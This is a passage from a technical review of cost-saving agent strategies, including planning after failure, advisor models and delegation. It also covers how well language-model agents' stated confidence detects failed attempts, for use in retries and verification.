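On the basic problems, PaT's accuracy was 0.6 to 2.0 points higher with every model, and it cost about 60% as much on average. With 339 problems, any one of these differences in accuracy could be due to chance, although all six favor PaT. The cost saving is much clearer. PaT was also faster, taking 11 seconds per HumanEval problem with Qwen3 4B, compared with 20 for FunCoder.

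On the hard problems, PaT again scored higher with every model, but it cost 38% more than FunCoder with Qwen3 4B and 54% more with Llama 3.1 8B. Yoon and colleagues call the difference for Qwen3 4B "marginal", which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. They correctly attribute the extra cost to weak models failing more often, since each failure triggers the planner. PaT's prompt also requires the planner to split the problem, whereas FunCoder's only permits it, and PaT split far more problems at every level of difficulty.

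Most of FunCoder's cost on basic problems seems to come from writing and testing many candidates, rather than from planning first. It writes ten or more candidates for each function and PaT writes five, so FunCoder would probably cost more even if both planned at the same moment. CodeT, another method in the comparison, writes 11 candidates and never plans. It cost 8.2 times as much as a direct attempt with Qwen3 14B and 7.6 times with Qwen3 32B, nearly as much as FunCoder. Testing a version of PaT that planned first but was otherwise the same would have shown how much of PaT's saving comes from planning later, but Yoon and colleagues do not report such a test.

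The Qwen3 models also ran with reasoning turned off. A model that reasons before it writes can do some planning within its first attempt, so the gain from a separate planner may be smaller for current models.

### A small executor with a large planner

PaT suits a mixed pair of models because the planner runs only on problems the executor has failed to solve. The next table shows results on the basic problems, with costs relative to running PaT with Qwen3 32B in both roles.

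| Executor | Same model as planner | Qwen3 32B as planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 4B** | 83.13% at 0.14 | 84.78% at 0.18 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 85.58% at 0.25 | 87.39% at 0.31 |
| **Qwen3 14B** | 86.18% at 0.47 | 87.53% at 0.49 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 88.37% at 1.00 | 88.37% at 1.00 |

With the 32B model as planner and the 8B model as executor, PaT scored within a point, or three to four problems, of using the 32B model for both roles, at 31% of the cost. Compared with using the 8B model for both, the 32B planner added 1.8 points and raised the cost by about a quarter.

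However, the 69% saving is relative to PaT with the 32B model in both roles, which costs 5.1 times as much as asking that model for one program. The mixed pair therefore costs about 1.6 times as much as a single direct attempt by the 32B model. The direct attempt solves 83.35% of the problems, and the mixed pair solves four percentage points more.

### When trying first saves money

The cost of each order depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the share of tasks that the first attempt solves, *F* the cost of a failed attempt and *O* the cost of planning one task. Trying first saves *O* on the share *s* and wastes *F* on the rest, so it is cheaper than planning first if

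*s* × *O* > (1 − *s*) × *F*,

assuming that the agent does the same work once it has a plan.

When Qwen3 4B wrote five programs per problem without a planner, it solved about 77% of the basic problems and 27% of the hard ones. At a 77% success rate, trying first saves money if planning costs more than 0.3 times as much as a failed attempt. At 27%, it saves money only if planning costs more than 2.7 times as much. This fits the results above, where PaT was cheap on basic problems and expensive for weak models on hard ones.

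#### The cost condition for a mixed pair

Yoon and colleagues derive a condition for a different comparison, between a mixed pair that tries first and a large model working alone. They assume that each model solves every task up to its own difficulty limit and none above it. Solving a task costs its difficulty times the model's price per unit of difficulty, and a failed attempt costs as much as the hardest task the model can solve.

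Suppose the large model has a limit of 100 and a price of 1 per unit of difficulty, and task difficulties are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The average difficulty is 50, so using the large model alone costs an average of 50 per task.

Now suppose the planner splits each task it receives into four equal subtasks. The executor needs a limit of at least 25 to solve a quarter of the hardest task. If price rises in proportion to capability (linear scaling), a model with a limit of 25 has a price of 0.25. The pair's average cost has two parts:

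- The executor's successful work costs 0.25 times the difficulty, whether it solves the task whole or in four pieces. That is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 on average.
- Three quarters of the tasks are harder than 25. Each of these also incurs a failed attempt, which costs 25 × 0.25 = 6.25, and the planning overhead *O*. That adds 0.75 × (6.25 + *O*), or 4.69 + 0.75 × *O*.

The total is 17.19 + 0.75 × *O*. The pair is cheaper than the large model alone if this is below 50, which means that *O* has to be below 43.75. With *n* subtasks and linear scaling, the general condition is

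*O* < (1/2 − 1/*n*²) × large model's limit × large model's price.

Trying first can meet this condition and still cost more than planning first. If the same pair planned every task at the start, it would avoid the failed attempts but plan the easy tasks too. It would then cost 12.5 + *O*, compared with 17.19 + 0.75 × *O* for trying first. In this example, planning first is cheapest when the overhead *O* is below 18.75, trying first is cheapest between 18.75 and 43.75, and the large model alone is cheapest above that.

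Trying first looks much better when the executor is closer to the planner in ability. Yoon and colleagues fitted their scaling law to the four Qwen3 models on HumanEval, and by that fit the 4B model has about 80% of the 32B model's capability at 16% of its price. With those figures, trying first in the same example would beat planning first when the overhead is above about 3, and beat the large model alone when it is below about 200.

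The model makes assumptions that favor the pair. It assumes that the subtasks are independent and equal in size, and that their difficulties add up to exactly that of the original task. The subtasks of the Ignacio Esparza question were not independent. It also assumes that every plan is right, that the agent recognizes failures at no cost, and that the large model could solve every task by itself. The 32B model solved only 30.8% of the competition problems in one direct attempt.

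Yoon and colleagues also derive a formula for the cheapest executor, which gives a price almost identical to the 4B model's. This only weakly supports the theory, because the 4B model was the cheapest they tested and they had fitted the formula to the same experiments.

### Training a model to choose the moment

PaT calls the planner only after an attempt has finished and failed, but on a long task, an agent may need a new plan well before then. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to decide before each action whether to write a new plan or keep the current one.

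In their account, a new plan is worth writing if the expected improvement in future rewards exceeds its cost. That cost includes the tokens in the plan, any delay, and instability, which is the harm from changing direction too often. The agent does not calculate any of this directly. During training it receives a reward of

*R* − *d* × *C*

at each step, where *R* is the reward from the task, *C* is the token cost of a plan, and *d* is 1 if the agent wrote a plan and 0 if it didn't. Instability needs no separate penalty, since an agent that keeps changing its mind earns less from the task.

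Paglieri and colleagues first showed that how often an agent plans matters. They had Llama 3.3 70B plan at fixed intervals in two settings: Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and a search through a network that was only partly visible to the agent. In both, the agent did best when it planned every few steps. Planning before every action was worse, and in the network search it led to the most backtracking. Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it tended to plan either always or never.

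The training therefore had two stages. First, the 70B model played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning every 2 to 12 steps, and Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate it. Then the 8B model played Crafter itself and learned from the rewards. Without the first stage, an agent that was free to plan learned less well than one that never planned.

The trained 8B agent scored 0.387 on Crafter, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. That comparison mostly shows the value of training on the game, which the 70B model had not had. A better comparison is with an 8B agent trained on the same games with the plans removed and then given the same second stage of training. The planning agent learned faster and got further in the game than the agent trained without plans.

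Yoon and colleagues object that this kind of approach needs extra training and auxiliary models. Paglieri and colleagues' agent does need extra training, but it is a single model with no separate component for deciding when to plan. A more serious limitation is that they trained it only on Crafter, so it is unclear whether the skill would carry over to web research or programming. When they raised the penalty for planning, the agent planned less without playing much worse, which suggests it had come to depend less on written plans.

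### Asking for advice partway through

Anthropic's advisor tool lets the executor decide when to ask for a plan, and the developer doesn't have to do any special training. The executor, a cheap model, does the task from start to finish and can call a stronger model for advice. The stronger model reads the full record of the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or a recommendation to stop. It can't use tools, and it doesn't assign subtasks.

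Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% on BrowseComp alone and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. With all 1,266 questions, that gain is far too large to be chance. The pair scored 29% lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, which puts Sonnet at about 58%, but cost 85% less per task and about a fifth as much per correct answer.

Anthropic does not report how much the advice added to Haiku's own cost, or how Haiku would have scored if the same money had been spent on retries. If Haiku made two independent attempts and always recognized a right answer, it would score about 36%. Real retries would score lower, so the advice probably helped more than one retry would have, but more retries might do about as well.

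The benefit for Sonnet was smaller. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages, an Opus advisor raised Sonnet's score by 2.7 points and cut the cost by 11.9%. But Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, and it had Anthropic's recommended coding prompt only when it had an advisor. These differences could account for some of the gain, some of the saving, or both.

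#### When the executor should ask

The launch announcement describes an executor that asks for help when it reaches a decision it can't handle. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the current documentation for the feature, which is still in beta, recommends asking earlier. The suggested prompt for coding tells the executor to look at the relevant files, then consult the advisor before writing anything. The executor should ask again when it gets stuck and before it declares the task finished. A typical task involves two or three calls to the advisor.

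This schedule falls between planning first and planning after a failure. The advisor sees what the executor found in its initial exploration, so it has to guess less than a planner that has only the question. It can still correct a bad approach before the executor has done much work on it.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the best time to ask for advice depends on the model and the task. When Haiku 4.5 did not ask in its first turn, a reminder before its second turn raised its success rate by about 7 points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's success rate. On tasks where the executor would otherwise have waited until its seventh turn or later, early reminders were associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The executor asked before it had learned much, and the early request sometimes replaced a later, better-informed one.

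A stricter rule had similarly mixed effects. Requiring Haiku to consult the advisor before its first change to a file, and giving it other instructions to ask early, raised its success rate on coding tasks by about 7.5 points. Nearly the same prompt lowered its accuracy on a browsing test by about 4 points. A similar rule helped Opus on tasks where it had been asking too rarely, but Opus also asked for plans it did not need, and the net effect on a mix of tasks was close to zero.

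#### What a piece of advice costs

The advisor's reply is short, typically 1,400 to 1,800 tokens including its hidden reasoning. When the executor's record is long, reading it costs more than the reply, although Anthropic describes the reply as the largest part of the advisor's cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,600-token reply costs 6.4 cents, the same as reading 8,000 tokens. Reading a 50,000-token record costs 40 cents, or 86% of the call's total cost.

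Caching helps if the executor calls the advisor more than once. Suppose it calls Fable 5.2 when the record is 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 tokens long. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) gives the price of writing to a five-minute cache as 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading from the cache costs 20 cents per million tokens with Fable 5.2. The advisor's input for the three calls therefore costs $2.40 without caching and $1.53 with it, provided that the cache does not expire between calls. The advisor's cache is off by default, and Anthropic recommends turning it on only for conversations with about three calls or more.

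### Advice or delegation

Anthropic also supports the opposite arrangement, in which the stronger model plans first and hands subtasks to cheaper ones. *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, published by The Decoder, gives the company's results for both. Claude Sonnet 5 as the executor with Fable 5 as the advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost, with roughly one call for advice per task. Fable 5 as the planner with several copies of Sonnet 5 as executors reached 96% of Fable 5's score on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost.

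Planning first looks better on both counts, but the figures come from different benchmarks, and web searches are often easier to split than software fixes. Neither figure shows how the other approach would have done on the same tasks.

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* recommends choosing between delegation and an advisor based on how the work is structured. Delegation suits jobs with several well-defined parts, especially if they need different tools or can run in parallel. An advisor, a stronger model consulted at a few important points, suits a job that one agent should carry through. A developer can also turn on both and let the agent choose.

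For many tasks, a single strong model may be cheaper than planning first or planning after a failure. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommends starting with the most capable model generally available and adjusting its effort setting, which controls how much work it does before it answers. A stronger model often needs fewer turns, so it can cost less per task despite a higher price per token. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding benchmark, Martin reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Much of that saving came from cheaper cached tokens, but even at Fable 5's prices, Fable 5.1 would have cost about 40% less.

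## How can an agent tell that its attempt has failed?

Retrying and late planning save money only if the agent notices when an attempt has failed. A coding agent can often run tests, but a web-search agent with a plausible answer usually has no equivalent check, so it has to rely on a model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. These estimates are usually far too high, but they can still help the agent detect failures if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

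### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two agents answer the same five questions, get the same two right, and state their confidence in each answer.

| Question | Outcome | Agent A's confidence | Agent B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Right | 98% | 40% |
| **2** | Right | 94% | 40% |
| **3** | Wrong | 92% | 40% |
| **4** | Wrong | 86% | 40% |
| **5** | Wrong | 80% | 40% |

A badly calibrated agent's confidence can be a more useful retry trigger than a perfectly calibrated agent's. Agent A has an average confidence of 90% and a success rate of 40%. If it retries whenever its confidence is below 93%, it retries the three wrong answers and keeps the two right ones. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so it can only retry everything or nothing.

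Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

Agent A has three answers with confidence in the 90s. Their mean confidence is 94.7% and their success rate is 66.7%, a gap of 28 points. Its two answers with confidence in the 80s have a mean confidence of 83% and are both wrong, a gap of 83 points. Agent A's ECE is therefore 3/5 × 28 + 2/5 × 83 = 50 points, or 0.50. Agent B's ECE is 0.

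AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Each agent has two right and three wrong answers, which make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For agent A, the right answer has the higher confidence in all six pairs, so its AUROC is 1. For agent B, all six pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. If agent A's second answer had been wrong and its third right, the right answer would have the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, and its AUROC would be 0.83.

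The Brier score mixes the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Agent B scores better than agent A, 0.24 to 0.45, although agent B's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent whose stated confidence always equals its success rate *p* gets a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*).

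AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Subtracting 50 points from all of agent A's confidences would make its average confidence correct and leave its AUROC at 1. A developer with enough past attempts can easily make this kind of correction, but it won't fix a bad ranking.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose software problems typically need changes to several files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, once before the attempt and once after seeing the finished patch. In a further condition, it had to look for bugs in the patch before estimating. The second copy could read the code but not run it. In the table, each estimate is an average over the 100 tasks, with the AUROC in brackets.

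| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Looking for bugs gave the best calibration for every model. Compared with an ordinary review, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

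One patch that failed was meant to make OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return a missing identifier by adding it to the list of fields the site fetches. The ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that the patch would succeed. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the response, and estimated a 25% chance.

The bug hunt, however, lowered GPT's estimates about equally for successful patches (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for failed patches than for successful ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 without a second review. But because GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, a well-fitted curve gives nearly every patch a probability close to 35%, which makes GPT much like agent B.

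None of the estimates beat a constant guess equal to the model's actual success rate. The best Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, whereas the constant guess would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

Estimates made during the attempt were no more helpful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. An agent that stopped when its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned some attempts that were going to succeed.

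Other studies find the same overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five sets of shopping, household and website tasks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66.

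### Research agents rank their answers well, but late

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied web research and found more encouraging results. Five open-weight models answered questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried each question eight times and stated its confidence at every step.

At the end of a run, the models' stated confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. The models were still overconfident, with a mean confidence of 65% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34, so they resemble agent A. Halfway through a run, mean confidence was 77%, although only 31% of runs went on to succeed, and the AUROC was 0.60. The AUROC was still below 0.70 when runs were 90% complete.

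Confidence separates failures from successes much better at the end of an attempt than halfway through. On average, 62 of every 100 attempts failed. Based on the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report, a trigger that fires when final confidence is below 90% would catch about 47 of those 62 failures and wrongly flag about 6 of the 38 successes. The same threshold applied halfway through would catch about 60 failures but also flag 33 successes, so it would restart nearly every attempt. The threshold has to be high because of the overconfidence. At 80%, the final trigger would catch only 29 failures.

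The halfway gap between 77% and 31% comes partly from how the question was worded. In the main experiments, the agent had to rate how likely its next search or page visit was to find relevant information, and a search can easily do that in a run that eventually fails. But the wording doesn't seem to explain the weak early ranking. Li and colleagues tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, using one model on two of the benchmarks, and ranking was again poor until late in the run.

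Their explanation is that the agents keep changing direction. At least 87% of BrowseComp runs included a switch to a new line of search, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of laureates, and its confidence fell from 70% to 60%. Both scores were for searches that it later abandoned. It then combined the clues, found Francis L. Bartels, and finished at 95% confidence.

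Confidence became more informative after the last switch. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the AUROC on hard questions rose from 0.49 just before the switch to 0.74 five steps after it, and also rose on medium and easy questions. But the steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has seen more evidence, so this doesn't prove that switching is the cause.

A second model can sometimes detect a failing run earlier than the agent's own confidence can. When GLM-5.1 checked GLM-4.7's runs for repeated failed searches, its AUROC halfway through was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

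### Is it better to ask before or after?

Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before an attempt tended to rank tasks better than reviews of the finished work. Li and colleagues found that the last step was by far the best time to ask for an estimate, but the two results conflict less than they appear to.

| | Software patches | Web research |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | 100 | 646 |
| **Who gives the estimate** | A second copy of the model | The agent itself |
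| **Evidence at the end** | The patch, and code the reviewer cannot run | The full record of the run |
| **Early AUROC** | 0.53 to 0.64, before the attempt | 0.60 on average, halfway through |
| **Final AUROC** | 0.51 to 0.58, for an ordinary review | 0.74 to 0.92 |

Both studies found that early estimates were weak. Asking for an estimate before rather than after a coding attempt gave an advantage of only 2 to 9 points, which could be due to chance. For example, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

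The two studies disagree mainly about estimates made at the end, where the gap between 0.58 and 0.85 is too large to be chance. Coding alone doesn't explain the gap, because three of the models that Li and colleagues tested reached final AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Those agents had run commands and seen the output, whereas the reviewers of the software patches had only read code. This probably explains much of the difference, although the two studies also used different models.

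Some failures may also be easier to recognize in web research than in coding, where a finished patch usually looks complete whether or not it works. Xia and colleagues found that long searches often end with no answer, or with one the model labels as uncertain.

Estimates made halfway through an attempt had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 on TerminalBench, better than in web research. Agents on TerminalBench also changed direction less often, perhaps because commands make changes that are awkward to undo. A coding agent may therefore have more reason than a search agent to stop a bad attempt early.

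### Using the record of the whole run

A developer can estimate an agent's chance of success from the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, instead of asking the model for a number. A low probability means that the model could easily have written something else. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reduce these probabilities to 48 numbers per run, such as how much they vary within a step, how they change between steps, and how high they are at the first and last steps. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these numbers to a probability of success. The developer has to fit the weights to past runs with known outcomes.

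The next table compares the agent's stated confidence with the better of two versions of this method, which drops the less useful numbers.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SimpleQA (short facts)** | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| **GPQA (graduate science)** | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| **HLE** | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

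The largest gain in calibration came on HLE, where ranking barely improved. The method seems mainly to have learned that the agent rarely gets these questions right. Its Brier score there was 0.090, the same as an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would get by always stating 10% confidence. The gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are more useful for retries because ranking improved by about ten points.

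Weights fitted to one kind of question can fail on another. Those fitted to SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, but gave an ECE of 0.304 on GPQA. A version fitted to seven sets of questions, not including GAIA, was better calibrated on GAIA than weights fitted to GAIA itself, with an ECE of 0.118 compared with 0.142. However, it was worse at telling successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.647 compared with 0.686.

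The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal. It may add less to newer models. In the web research experiments, the agent's final stated confidence nearly always ranked runs better than any single measure based on token probabilities, and classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may reveal a failure earlier. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained simple classifiers on these activations. The classifiers predicted whether the current code was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and predicted the results of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. Only the company that makes the model, or someone who runs it on their own hardware, can use this method.

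### Training confidence on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state the chance that its current attempt would eventually succeed. After each attempt, every confidence *c* it had stated earned a reward of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 90% earns only 0.35.

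On ALFWorld's household tasks, training with four variants of this reward cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.05–0.12 and raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. Attempts succeeded about 20% of the time both before and after training. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56–66% did afterward.

Much of the improvement in calibration again came from learning to predict failure, as average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained model also ranked attempts better, but Hathidara shows that this came from recognizing hard tasks. Among attempts at the same task, the model was no better than before at predicting which would succeed. In TextWorld, a set of text games, training did improve these same-task predictions, by 7 points over the first three steps.

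An agent that recognizes only that a task is hard will retry the tasks on which another attempt is least likely to help. A useful retry trigger has to identify bad attempts at tasks the agent could solve. Most published AUROCs, including the 0.85 for web research, combine the ability to recognize hard tasks with the ability to recognize bad attempts. There is some evidence that the web research agents recognized more than difficulty, since GLM-4.7's AUROC after its last change of direction was between 0.74 and 0.82 within each of the three difficulty groups.

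The length of a run can also indicate whether it failed. Failed attempts at household tasks tend to run until the step limit, so a long run is probably a failed one. Matsnev scored GPT-5.1's ALFWorld runs using only one divided by the number of steps and got AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99, but an agent can detect that it has run out of steps without a confidence estimate.

An agent's confidence may also be low because the request is unclear, whatever the quality of the attempt. If a user asks for a shirt without giving a size, a second search is no more likely to find the right one. Matsnev had agents report separately how unclear the request was and ask a question if it was too unclear, which made them better at recognizing incomplete requests. The extra reporting may slightly reduce task success, which averaged 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt and 27.0% with the fullest one.

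### Do models act on their own confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is connected to what it does next, using multiple-choice questions that the model could decline to answer. For GPT-4o, confidence measured before declining was an option predicted which questions it later declined far better than question difficulty did.

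To test for a causal link, they changed the confidence of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its internal activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model answered 500 new questions. Gemma normally declined to answer 28% of them. It declined 66.5% when they lowered its confidence the most, and 7.0% when they raised it. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence between answering and declining, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

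The experiment shows that something inside the model controls whether it answers, but "confidence" may be too broad a term for it. Kumaran and colleagues chose the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in declining. The difference they added could therefore encode a tendency to answer rather than a belief that the answer is right. They ran this test on only one model, which gave single-token answers and used no tools, so the result is indirect evidence about agents.

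Models follow confidence thresholds loosely. When GPT-4o was told to decline if its confidence was below a given threshold, it declined too often. At 80% confidence, it declined half the time even when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the same instruction until the researchers reworded it. An agent that retries on low confidence should probably have the model state its confidence as a number and use ordinary software to compare that number with the threshold.

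### A check for every subtask

VeriMAP, a planner–executor system described in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), uses tests instead of confidence to detect failure. The planner writes each subtask and its tests at the same time. Some tests are short Python programs that check the format or content of the result. Others are plain-English instructions, such as "make sure the summary mentions these terms", and a language model judges whether the result meets them.

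The executor's result has to pass every check. If it fails one, the executor tries again with the error message or the judge's explanation, up to three attempts in all. If the subtask still fails, the planner writes a new plan using the record of the failure, and execution starts again from the beginning. The system stops after five rounds.

One competition problem asks whether there is a number *x* that never solves the equation

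(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0,

whatever the value of *a*. The executor rearranged the equation to give *a* as a fraction, saw that the denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, and returned both. But −2 makes the numerator zero too, and in fact solves the equation for every *a*. A general-purpose verifier accepted the wrong answer. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original expression to the next subtask along with a Python check, which caught the error, and the executor corrected it.

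The table gives accuracy with GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the executor. In the "general verifier" version, a model judges each result against the subtask's instructions, without checks from the planner.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | Planner, no checks | Planner, general verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiHopRAG (news questions)** | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
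| **HumanEval** | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| **BigCodeBench-Hard (programming)** | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| **GSM8K** | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| **Olympiads (competition mathematics)** | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP beat the general verifier by 12 points on the two hardest benchmarks, Olympiads and BigCodeBench-Hard. It beat GPT-4.1 alone by only 0.4 points on Olympiads and 4 points (three of 74 tasks) on BigCodeBench-Hard, but by almost 10 points on MultiHopRAG.

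Catching mistakes accounts for only part of VeriMAP's improvement. A version that carried on after failed checks, without retrying or replanning, still reached 89.2% accuracy on GSM8K and 32.0% on Olympiads, well above the planner without checks. This gain must come from better plans or from the fixed format in which VeriMAP's executors pass on their results. Acting on the failed checks added another 9 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks.

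The results also depended on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 68.4% on Olympiads, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, compared with 84.4% for Claude alone. A strong model that can already answer a question may do worse when it has to write a plan and checks for a weaker model.

Xu, Mitra and colleagues put VeriMAP's extra cost over a single agent on the order of a tenth of a cent per task. The planner's share of the cost rises because it writes the checks, but the executor is still the most expensive part. On programming tasks, the checks cost less than a general verifier because running Python uses no tokens. VeriMAP also makes more plans on hard problems, averaging 1.85 per task on BigCodeBench-Hard, compared with 1.07 for the general verifier. On easy problems like those in GSM8K, it costs more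 and has little room to improve accuracy.

### When the checks are missing or wrong

VeriMAP's final answers show how much a passed check is worth. The figures below are percentages of all tasks.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that passed | Right answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiHopRAG** | 21.8% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| **HumanEval** | 6.1% | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| **BigCodeBench-Hard** | 59.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
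| **GSM8K** | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| **Olympiads** | 58.8% | 55.4% | 1.0% |

On Olympiads, 94% of the wrong final answers had passed all their checks, and on GSM8K all of them had. This is partly because the system keeps trying until something passes, so the remaining wrong answers are mostly ones the checks could not catch. Users still learn very little from seeing that an answer has passed on these benchmarks.

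On BigCodeBench-Hard, programming checks rejected most of the wrong programs, all of which the general verifier had accepted, but they also rejected about half of the correct ones. PaT's generated tests are often faulty too, although its stopping rule limits the effect of these faults.

For web research, the planner can rarely write a program that checks whether an answer is true. VeriMAP ran an average of 7.6 checks per MultiHopRAG question, but 7.4 of them were written in plain English, so a language model had to judge them, and 97% of the wrong answers passed. AgentCARD's verifier helped when it was a better planner than the model it checked, so a stronger judge may help here too.

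A check can also be correct and still test the wrong thing, as when automatic checks approved James Cook in the question about Ignacio Esparza. If the planner misinterprets the task, its subtasks and checks will contain the same mistake.

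## What do confidence-triggered retries gain, and what do they cost?

In an experiment at Alibaba, retries triggered by low confidence raised a web-search agent's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 54.5%, using an average of 3.87 attempts per question. The gain in other settings depends mainly on how often the agent accepts wrong answers and how many of the questions it could answer given enough attempts.

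### How BrowseConf works

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, October 2025) uses a single search agent with no separate planner. The agent searches Google, reads web pages, and gives an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold. If the score is high enough, the agent returns the answer. Otherwise, it tries again, making up to ten attempts in total. If all ten fall short, it returns the answer with the highest confidence. An attempt that fills the 128,000-token context window counts as a failure.

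Like most agents, these were overconfident. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% to 94% were right at most 53% of the time. But accuracy was near zero when confidence was below 70% and more than double the overall average when it was above 95%.

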